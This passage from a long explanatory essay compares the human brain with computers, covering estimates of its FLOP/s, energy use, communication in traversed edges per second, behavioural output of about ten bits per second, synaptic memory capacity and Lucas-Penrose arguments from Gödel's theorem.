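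| Rubin, 16-bit | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^13 | 500 watts |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^14 | 40 watts |

The results in the third column differ by a factor of about 600,000, although the brain is the same in every row. The differences reflect progress in chips and the numerical precision they use.

Calculating energy use from an assumed number of operations is just as sensitive to its starting point as calculating operations from energy use. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer as capable as a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that engineers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Sandberg calculated that, at 25 nanojoules per operation, Krauss must have assumed about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most published estimates. He observed that this method can produce any energy figure, depending on the number of operations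 assumed.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because of its energy use. It compares the brain's 12 watts with the 21 million watts used by the Frontier supercomputer. But if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for one brain, Frontier's peak speed of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s is enough to do the arithmetic of about 1,700 brains, at about 12 kilowatts each.

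Whether the brain is more efficient than a current chip depends on which estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is right. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain uses one twenty-fifth of the power Rubin would need for 16-bit arithmetic. At 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, Rubin would need 5 watts for the arithmetic, a quarter of the brain's power. At 10^17, Rubin would need 50 kilowatts.

Chip ratings also leave out most of the energy used to fetch data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, 64,000 times as much. At those rates, the additions for 10^14 synaptic events per second would take 2 watts. If each event also required a fetch from memory, the fetches would take 130,000 watts. A synapse avoids these fetches because it stores its weight where it uses it.

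## Communication within the brain and to the outside

Moving data takes a computer time as well as energy, and for many problems this delay matters more than the speed of the arithmetic. The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers uses a test called Linpack, which solves dense systems of equations and reuses each number many times once a processor has fetched it. Another test, HPCG, solves systems in which nearly all the numbers are zero, so the processors do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), LineShine reached 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack but only 2.2 × 10^16 on HPCG, about the speed that Feng and colleagues' brain simulation sustained on the same machine.

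Linpack is also a poor guide to which machine moves data best. TOP500 (2026) gives Fugaku's Linpack speed as 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a fifth of LineShine's. But TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives Fugaku's HPCG speed as 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, nearly three-quarters of LineShine's.

AI Impacts argues that communication may be a better measure than arithmetic for comparing brains with computers. Communication matters more in larger machines, because the number of connections they need grows faster than the number of processors. The brain is a very large network and uses much of its energy and volume for axons, which evolution would probably have reduced if communication were not valuable. Communication is also easier to measure, because spikes carry most long-distance signals and researchers can count them without knowing what the brain computes with them.

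### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit used by the Graph500 benchmark. In the benchmark, a computer builds a large random graph, which is a network of nodes joined by edges, and picks 64 starting nodes. From each one, it visits all the neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. The search needs hardly any arithmetic, but each step reads from an unpredictable place in memory, often on a distant processor.

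A brain cannot run this benchmark, but it resembles a graph with neurons as nodes and synapses as edges. AI Impacts counts each synaptic event as one traversal of an edge. It estimates the number of synaptic events per second from synapse counts and firing rates, which gives the brain 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

In November 2014 the best computer score was 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of this range. Fugaku scored 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS on a later Graph500 list. Its test graph had 2^43 nodes and, at the benchmark's standard 16 edges per node, about 1.4 × 10^14 edges. Fugaku would therefore take about 0.7 seconds to search a graph with nearly as many edges as the brain has synapses.

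The comparison has several weaknesses. It leaves out communication inside neurons. A spike may also carry more information than a traversal because its timing matters, though AI Impacts points out that doubling the number of distinguishable times adds only one bit. The brain has far fewer nodes than Fugaku's graph and far more edges per node. Many of its connections are probably local, which should make them easier for a computer to follow than random ones.

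### From TEPS to FLOP/s

To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two scores for eight supercomputers and found an average of 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, its capacity would be:

Low: 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s

High: 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

AI Impacts prints slightly lower figures, 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16, because it quotes the average ratio but divides by the median, 1.9.

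AI Impacts' TEPS figure is the number of synaptic events per second, which most estimates based on computation also use, although AI Impacts describes its estimate as relatively independent of them. The only new element is the ratio of FLOPS to TEPS, which amounts to allowing about 590 FLOPs per synaptic event. This is nearly six times Carlsmith's high allowance for synaptic transmission, and it comes from the design of supercomputers rather than from anything about synapses.

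AI Impacts did not investigate whether the brain's ratio is likely to be similar, and the ratio varies widely even among supercomputers. On an older Graph500 list, a machine in Wuhan made up of 252 computers ranks above Frontier, which has a peak speed of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The Wuhan machine's core count matches four A100 graphics processors per computer, which would give it about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers.

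| Machine | TEPS | FLOP/s | FLOP/s per TEPS | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of AI Impacts' eight machines | – | – | 590 | 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |
| Wuhan | 1.2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^16 | 170 | 3 × 10^15 to 10^17 |
| Fugaku, older list | 1.4 × 10^14 | 4.4 × 10^17 | 3,200 | 6 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 |
| Fugaku, later list | 2.0 × 10^14 | 4.4 × 10^17 | 2,200 | 4 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^18 |
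| Frontier | under 1.2 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^18 | over 14,000 | over 2.5 × 10^17 to over 9 × 10^18 |

Using Frontier instead of the Wuhan machine raises the estimate for the brain by a factor of more than 80. The true factor could be much larger, because Frontier's place on the list gives only an upper limit for its TEPS. The Wuhan team wrote special graph-search software, which helps explain its high score. Fugaku's score rose by 47% between the two lists with the same number of nodes, so the ratio of FLOPS to TEPS can vary even for a single machine.

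The size of the graph matters too. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, lists a single-node machine that reached 1.8 × 10^12 TEPS on 83 watts. About 110 such machines would together match the score of Fugaku, which has 152,064 nodes. But the small machine searched a graph with 131,072 times fewer nodes than Fugaku's, so their combined score is weak evidence of how 110 of them would handle a large graph.

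Numerical precision is another problem. The FLOP/s in the table are for 64-bit arithmetic, and R&D World warns against comparing them with the much higher figures that manufacturers advertise for low-precision AI chips. Using the 16-bit rating of a chip like the V100 would raise the estimate for the brain more than tenfold.

The ratio probably gives too high an estimate for the brain. AI Impacts quotes John Gustafson of Intel as saying that manufacturers had made 64-bit arithmetic so fast that its speed hardly predicts performance across the full range of applications. If supercomputers can do arithmetic faster than they can communicate the data for it, applying their ratio to the brain assumes that the brain has the same excess capacity for arithmetic.

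### Carlsmith's comparison with a graphics processor

Carlsmith sketches another version of the communication method, based on suggestions from Paul Christiano. Suppose a neuron fires once per second and the timing of the spike is precise to one millisecond. The spike then picks out one of 1,000 possible moments, which conveys about 10 bits:

10^11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 10 bits = 10^12 bits, or about 10^11 bytes, per second

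This matches Christiano's figure for communication between nearby neurons. He puts long-distance communication across the brain at only 10^9 bytes per second. A V100 moves ten times as much data as the brain over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. Without other information, one might guess that the V100 also computes at least about as fast as the brain, which would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith compares this to guessing that Bob's cheesecake fillings are probably about as good as Maria's because his crusts are.

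Comparing other features of the V100 with the brain gives very different answers. The table shows how many V100s would match the brain in each respect and how much arithmetic that many V100s could do.

| Resource | V100 | Brain | V100s needed | Their combined FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 0.003 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 300 W | 20 W | 0.07 | 7 × 10^12 |
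| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3,000 to 30,000 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

Christiano's calculation also counts each spike once, although each spike reaches thousands of synapses. A V100 simulating those synapses would normally have to fetch a weight every time a spike arrives at one. At 10^14 arrivals per second and one byte per weight, that requires the memory bandwidth of 100 V100s, which together perform 10^16 FLOP/s. Much of the disagreement between this method and the TEPS-based one therefore comes from whether one counts spikes sent or spikes received.

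Carlsmith suggests that a better version of the argument would estimate how much a brain gains from extra communication compared with extra computation. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a brain with Christiano's short-distance bandwidth would do a billion FLOPs for every byte it moved, while a V100 does 100. Evolution would then seem to have produced a brain that uses too much energy and space for computation and too little for axons. The argument would be persuasive if computation and communication competed for resources in brains much as they do in chips, but nobody has shown that they do.

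Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight, mainly because he did not check the figures. He also notes that the best balance between communication and computation depends on the task, and that engineers and evolution face different constraints. The balance in computers has changed because graphics processors do more arithmetic for each byte they move than older processors did.

### Can a neuron with few outputs compute much?

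Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought that neurons receive and send too little information to be doing very complicated computation. If each spike carries 10 bits, a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, takes in 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. If it also fires once per second, it sends about 10 bits per second.

As a general argument this fails, because a short question can take an enormous amount of work to answer. RSA-240 is a number of about 800 bits that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes took about 900 core-years, meaning the work of one 2.1-gigahertz processor core for 900 years:

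900 years × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds per year × 2.1 × 10^9 cycles per second = 6 × 10^19 cycles

A neuron could receive an 800-bit product of two primes in less than a tenth of a second. The answer to the factoring problem is short too, since one prime has about 400 bits and division gives the other. Deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula can take a huge amount of computation, but the answer is a single bit.

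Neurons do not seem to factor numbers, however, and Carlsmith thinks the argument may still be good if somebody can make it precise. One way to do that is to count how often a neuron would have to reuse its input. Beniaguev and colleagues' network for imitating one neuron uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If the neuron did that much computation, it would perform at least 200,000 FLOPs for every bit it received. Factoring programs reuse their input this heavily by storing intermediate results and returning to them repeatedly. A neuron would need a similar mechanism, and would have to use it within the milliseconds or seconds before the input's effects faded.

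A neuron's small output also makes it easier to imitate in one respect. A model has to reproduce only about 10 bits per second and can ignore any internal detail that does not affect them. This is a reason to look for small models of neurons, as Spieler and colleagues did successfully, but it does not guarantee that a small model exists.

### Ten bits per second

The same contrast between input and output appears in a person as a whole. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. This rate measures how many different actions a person could take in a given time, weighted by how likely each one is, and excludes variation that doesn't matter to the task. When someone types, for example, the choice of letter counts, but small differences in how hard they press the key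 do not (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or two per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Forced to type random letters, which carry more information each, typists slow down sharply.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a champion who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The table gives some other results.

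| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The results span a factor of ten, so "about 10" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister say that the speech figure is too high because it doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. Their figure of 7 bits per second for Tetris seems too low. They allow 36 placements per piece, or 5.2 bits, so three to four pieces per second should give about 18 bits per second. They appear to have multiplied by the speed before taking the logarithm instead of after.

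The senses take in far more information than people put out. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. The optic nerve carries at most about 10^8 bits per second, based on a million fibres firing 50 times per second at two bits per spike. Dividing an input of roughly 10^9 bits per second by an output of 10 bits per second gives a ratio of 10^8, which Zheng and Meister call the sifting number and regard as unexplained.

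They also say that a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. They assume a few spikes per second and cite Lennie, whose central estimate was 0.16 per second. At two bits per spike, the average neuron would then send about 0.3 bits per second, though the comparison still holds for busy neurons.

### Objections to the figure

Zheng and Meister argue that people do not take in much more than 10 bits per second, though many feel that they do. They note that vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and that people notice little outside their attention. They also consider an artist who draws cities from memory after a helicopter flight. Even if he correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have acquired only about 4 bits per second.

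Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, accepted the argument for conscious tasks but told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. His objection is sound, because a person who types while sitting upright is also balancing, and the typing figure includes only the text.

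Even a complete count of the bits in a person's behaviour would not measure the computation behind it, because the number of bits in an action depends on how many alternatives it ruled out. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, whether they think for ten minutes or pick at random. The count also leaves out the computation needed to reduce 10^8 bits per second from the optic nerve to the few that matter.

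Insects show a similar gap. Zheng and Meister calculated an output of 0.62 bits per second from recordings of the turning force a tethered fly produced as its surroundings rotated. One neuron in the fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about the same kind of motion.

Zheng and Meister think that the brain has surprisingly many neurons for such slow thinking. A realistic model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000 neurons, while the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. They suggest that the extra neurons may be needed to switch between tasks. Making tea, for example, involves 45 subtasks, each of which needs different information from the senses.

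Artificial systems differ widely in how much computation they use per bit of output, so output rate is a poor guide to computation. EfficientNet-B2 uses 10^9 FLOPs to choose one of 1,000 labels, which is 10 bits, or 10^8 FLOPs per bit. DeepSeek-V3 uses 7.4 × 10^10 FLOPs per token, or about 2 × 10^10 per bit if a token has four characters of one bit each. Factoring RSA-240 took 1.5 × 10^17 processor cycles for each bit of the smaller prime. To output 10 bits per second, these three would need 10^9 FLOP/s, 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s and 1.5 × 10^18 cycles per second, respectively.

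## How much information the brain can store

People output only about ten bits per second, but they remember some of what they learn for decades, so a machine that matched the brain would need a large memory as well as fast arithmetic. Published estimates of the brain's memory capacity range from about 10^9 to 10^20 bits. Much of the gap arises because the estimates are of different things: the possible states of the brain's parts, the information its synapses hold, and what people demonstrably remember.

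### Early estimates and physical states

Von Neumann estimated that human memory holds 2.8 × 10^20 bits, assuming that people keep everything their nerve cells take in. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each would have to store 280,000 to 2.8 million bits on average. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, called the estimate almost certainly too high. Researchers no longer assume total retention, because people fail tests on material they saw days or even minutes earlier.

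Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) reported estimates of 10^10 to 10^15 bits and favoured the lower ones. In passages that Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote, Turing supposed that most of this capacity held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) to pass as human in a written conversation, at least with a blind questioner.

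A system with 2^N possible states stores N bits, and confusing the two numbers greatly overstates capacity. Borresen and O'Brien treat each neuron as a switch, calculate a number of states with hundreds of billions of digits, and report that number as bits. Under their assumption, the brain's 86 billion neurons would store 86 billion bits, or about 11 gigabytes.

Borresen and O'Brien then count the ways neurons could form groups that fire together, and the orders in which those groups could fire. Their final bound is far too high because they put all the possible groupings in order, rather than the groups within a single grouping. Three neurons, for example, can be grouped in five ways, but a brain is in only one of these groupings at a time, so there are at most three groups to put in order. With the correct count, their scheme allows about 35 bits per neuron, or 3 × 10^12 bits in all.

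These are also states of activity, which change within a fraction of a second. Long-term memories last much longer, so most neuroscientists look for them in the synapses, although some think molecules inside cells store memories too.

### Bits per synapse

A synapse can store more information if the brain sets its strength more precisely. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured this precision by comparing pairs of synapses that a single axon sometimes makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and share the same receiving cell, so they should be equally strong if past activity determines strength. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

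Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus containing 287 complete dendritic spines. The volume of a spine's head is closely related to the strength of its synapse, so they compared head volumes in pairs of spines that shared both an axon and a dendrite. They used ten pairs from this block and seven from two other rats. The typical variation within a pair was 8.3% of the pair's average volume, compared with 39% for spines that shared an axon but not a dendrite.

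The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many distinguishable sizes fit into this range, the team used signal detection theory, which describes how well an ideal observer can tell a signal from noise. They spaced the sizes so that such an observer would classify a spine correctly 69% of the time, which makes each size about 17% larger than the one before:

log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) = 26 sizes

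log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits

The 1.015 is the number of standard deviations either side of the average that contains 69% of a bell curve. Bartol and colleagues present 26 as a minimum, because measurement errors would make the paired spines look less alike than they are. But an observer who is wrong 31% of the time does not recover all 4.7 bits. If the 8.3% variation is random noise that follows a bell curve, about 3.6 bits are recoverable.

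The brain cannot read a synapse's strength this precisely from a single spike, because many spikes release no neurotransmitter. For the same reason, a synapse needs many spikes to set its strength this precisely. If it releases neurotransmitter for one spike in ten, it must average over about 1,300 spikes, which takes about 22 minutes at one spike per second.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues from the same group later reanalysed the block in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), using a method that depends less on extreme values. They sorted the spines into non-overlapping size classes and found 24, give or take five. Some classes contained more spines than others, which reduced the information from a possible 4.6 bits to 4.1. Adding one very large spine from an older study raised the count to 25, but would have raised it to 39 with the 2015 method.

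The figure also differs between parts of the hippocampus and changes with experience. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat et al., 2022) reports about 3 bits and ten sizes in another set of synapses after strong stimulation. The stimulation increased the number of sizes for at least two hours.

Other experiments suggest that a synapse may store as little as one bit. In 1998 Carl Petersen and colleagues stimulated what appeared to be single synapses in slices of hippocampus and found that they strengthened in one jump instead of gradually. In 2005 Daniel O'Connor and colleagues saw synapses both strengthen and weaken in such jumps. These results do not directly contradict the spine measurements, which compared many synapses at one moment and did not follow any one synapse through 26 sizes. But if each synapse switched between two levels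 set by chance, the paired spines would not match so closely.

Applying 4.7 bits to the whole brain gives:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 6 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 bytes

If each synapse stores about 4.7 bits, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses could hold 60 to 600 terabytes, or about 120 terabytes at the more likely count of 2 × 10^14. At one bit per synapse, the range is 12 to 125 terabytes. Both ranges extrapolate from measurements in rodent hippocampus to the entire human brain. Sharma uses 10^15 bytes (1,000 terabytes), which would require 8 bits at each of 10^15 synapses.

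A synapse can store information in its position as well as in its strength. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* treats the growth of a new synapse as a choice among possible targets. Choosing one of 1,000 targets stores about 10 bits, more than twice as much as the synapse's strength stores.

### What a network can recall

These totals describe how much an observer could learn by examining every synapse. The brain itself has to recover memories through the activity of its neurons, and memories that share synapses interfere with one another.

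John Hopfield's 1982 model shows how this limits capacity. Each of N neurons has the value +1 or −1 and connects to all the others. To store a pattern, the network multiplies the values of each pair of neurons and adds the result to the weight between them. To recall it, the network starts from a damaged copy, and each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of its total weighted input. The right pattern contributes about N to that input. The other stored patterns contribute random amounts that partly cancel, leaving a typical error of √(PN) for P patterns. Recall works while N is well above this error and collapses when P exceeds about 0.138N. With 1,000 neurons, the limit is 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each:

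138 × 1,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 weights ≈ 0.14 bits per weight

Each weight is then the sum of 138 terms and takes about 4.6 bits to record, almost exactly what Bartol and colleagues found at a synapse. The network can return only a thirty-third of that, or about 0.14 bits per weight. At that rate, a brain with 2 × 10^14 synapses would hold about 3.5 terabytes of recoverable patterns.

Other designs do better. According to *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system*, the number of retrievable patterns grows with the number of modifiable synapses on each neuron, and is larger when fewer neurons are active in each pattern. Patterns with fewer active neurons each contain less information, so the total information grows more slowly than the number of patterns. In the classic Willshaw model, which has on-or-off synapses and very few active neurons, the theoretical maximum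 is 0.69 bits per synapse. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel extended such calculations in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (2014) to networks that are shown each pattern only once, as people often are.

The number of strengths a synapse can take may therefore matter less than multiplying by 4.7 suggests. Barrett and van Rossum note in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (2008) that new memories automatically overwrite old ones when synapses have only a few possible strengths. But they calculate that, with roughly as many synapses per neuron as biological neurons have, these networks store about as much as networks with continuous, unlimited weights. Theorists are still working out how much information groups of synapses hold jointly, which is the subject of *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026).

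### What people remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, the physicist of the Landauer limit) based his estimate on memory experiments rather than synapses. In 1986 he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests sensitive enough to detect vague memories, such as multiple-choice questions. Comparing their scores with those of people who had not seen the material showed how much they had learned rather than guessed. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided by the study time.

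Merkle reports that people in the memory experiments Landauer analyzed remembered close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over 60 years with 16 waking hours a day, that rate would add up to about 2.5 × 10^9 bits, or 300 megabytes, if nothing is forgotten. Landauer estimated around 10^9 bits. At 4.7 bits each, 2 × 10^14 synapses could store nearly a million times Landauer's estimate.

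Experiments on picture memory seem to suggest a much larger capacity. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), Standing showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. In a later test they saw pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and picked the old one 83% of the time. After correcting for lucky guesses, Standing estimated that they had retained 6,600. The number of pictures retained grew as a power law of the number shown, with no sign of an upper limit, and he calculated that people shown a million striking pictures would remember 731,400.

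However, recognising a picture takes little information. A record that always identifies old pictures but mistakes a third of new ones for old would give a score of 83% on pairs of one old and one new picture, if the viewer guesses when both seem familiar. In theory, such a record needs only log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per picture, while Landauer's rate would allow ten bits in five seconds. The old and new pictures were also quite different, so people may have kept only the gist of each scene, as *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out. Standing's result is therefore compatible with Landauer's estimate.

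Tests of memory for detail are better evidence for a higher figure. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 objects, and they could usually tell an object they had seen from the same object in a different state. People also have some memories they can't consciously recall. In *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment*, earlier exposure to unfamiliar shapes still affected people's judgments about three weeks later.

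Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle either. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) responded to his work, and he replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, a title that describes his figure well.

### Parameters and synapses

Researchers can test the memory of artificial networks more directly because they control the data the networks are trained on. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared often enough in their training data. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns and can only be memorised. They added data until the models could hold no more, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing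 each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only slightly.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a whole network could reproduce, whereas Bartol and colleagues measured how finely a synapse's size varies. Their results are therefore not directly comparable, even though the numbers are close. The 4.7 bits per synapse are more comparable to the 16 bits that a computer uses to store a parameter, and the 3.6 bits per parameter to the 0.14 bits per weight of a Hopfield network.

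A brain may need many copies of the same connection because each synapse acts in only one place, whereas a vision model can apply the same parameters to every part of an image. At 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would hold 2.4 × 10^12 bits. That is over 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person, although the model has only about one parameter for every 300 synapses in a brain. Synapse counts may therefore greatly overstate the memory a machine needs to store what a person knows.

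### Memory as a limit on machines

One Rubin graphics processor exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, but its fast memory holds only 288 gigabytes. The number of processors needed therefore depends on what the machine has to store:

| What the machine stores | Bits | Terabytes | Rubin processors needed for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's lifetime of input | 2.8 × 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^7 | 120 million |
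| 2 × 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits | 9.4 × 10^14 | 118 | 410 |
| 2 × 10^14 synapses at one bit | 2 × 10^14 | 25 | 87 |
| Recoverable patterns at 0.14 bits per synapse | 2.8 × 10^13 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Landauer's estimate | 10^9 | 0.0001 | 1 |

A machine that copies the brain's synapses needs the amount of storage in the second or third row. It could use less only if engineers found a more compact way to store the same knowledge. It may also need more, because it has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, about eight times as many as recording the synapse's strength. *On human nanoscale synaptome* includes such identifiers even in its simplest model of a synapse.

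The machine must also read its memory quickly. Sharma gives Rubin's memory speed as about 22 terabytes per second. At that speed, five processors could fetch a one-byte weight for each of 10^14 synaptic events per second, which is far fewer than the 410 needed to hold the weights. But a program that read all 2 × 10^14 weights every millisecond would need about 9,000 processors.

Slower storage is much cheaper. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite a 2017 price of five cents per gigabyte, at which 118 terabytes of hard drive storage would cost about $6,000. But a hard drive can fetch only around 100 scattered items per second, so handling 10^14 synaptic events per second would take a trillion drives.

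## Claims that the brain uses quantum or non-computable processes

Every estimate of the brain's FLOP/s assumes that a computer with enough speed and memory, and the right program, could do what a brain does. Carlsmith grants this at the start of his study without arguing for it. A few philosophers and physicists deny it, often as part of a theory about quantum mechanics, and the debate tends to run together three separate claims:

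- Quantum effects play some part in how the brain works.
- The brain gains computing power from quantum effects.
- The brain does something that no computer can do, however fast.

Only non-computable processes in the brain would make every FLOP/s figure irrelevant. Quantum effects play some part in the brain, since all chemistry depends on them, but transistors depend on them too, and a laptop is still an ordinary computer. A brain that gained computing power from quantum effects would be a kind of quantum computer, which an ordinary computer can simulate, though sometimes only with an enormous amount of computation.

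### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that the mind does something non-computable comes from logic, not physics. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, based it on a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. The argument has four steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
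2. For any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic, one can construct a sentence that means "this sentence cannot be proved in the system". The system cannot prove it without contradicting itself.
3. The sentence is therefore true, and a person can see that it is.
4. So for any machine, there is a truth that a person can see and the machine cannot produce.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms does not help, because the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas accepts that machines may be far better than people at arithmetic in general, since his argument requires only that each machine has some truth it cannot prove.

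The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. A person can see only that it is true if the system is consistent, and Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the system can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If human reasoning is equivalent to some enormous formal system, we should expect people to be unable to tell whether that system is consistent. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the system might be too complex for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

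Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people withdraw a contradiction when they notice one. He also thinks we must assume we are consistent in order to think at all. But having to assume something does not make it true, and an inconsistency can stay hidden for a long time. Lucas himself mentions early set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be contradictory.

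Another objection is that a person says only a finite number of things in a lifetime, so a machine could in principle store them all. Lucas answers that his argument is about what a person could do, not what they happen to do. It therefore concerns an unlimited range of possible problems, while an estimate based on task performance concerns what brains achieve in limited time.

### Penrose's version

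The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first argues that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they could know to be sound, where a sound algorithm is one that produces only true statements. Chalmers accepts this, but mathematicians might use a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound.

Penrose (1996) finds this far-fetched, because the algorithm would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot, and such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks evolution favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computational. Chalmers replies that the algorithm could be something like a simulation of a whole brain, rather than a list of axioms and rules that a mathematician could check one by one.

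The 1994 book also contains an argument that does not require anyone to check their own algorithm. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's mathematical reasoning. She trusts her reasoning, so F must be sound. If she adds the statement "I am F" to it, the larger system F′ must be sound too, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. She worked this out from the assumption that she is F, so F′ should be able to prove it. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures all of her mathematical reasoning.

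Chalmers thinks the contradiction comes from a person's certainty that they are sound, not from the assumption that they are a formal system. This certainty leads to a contradiction even without that assumption. Suppose the person considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If they believed it, it would be false and they would be unsound. Because they are certain that they are sound, they conclude that they do not believe it. But that is what the sentence says, so they now believe it and have contradicted themselves.

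Penrose answered that a reasoner needs to trust itself only about statements that a particular computation never stops. Chalmers's sentence is not of this kind, so Penrose thinks his argument survives. He also says that mathematicians' mistakes do not matter, because mathematicians can correct them by a standard they can recognise.

Logicians have since tried to make the argument precise. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about themselves, and such notions tend to lead to paradoxes. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Penrose's overall strategy works in one theory, but only by relying on a feature that the paper considers pathological. Gödel himself concluded only that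 either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Such problems would not prevent a machine from computing what a brain does.

### Proofs by AI systems

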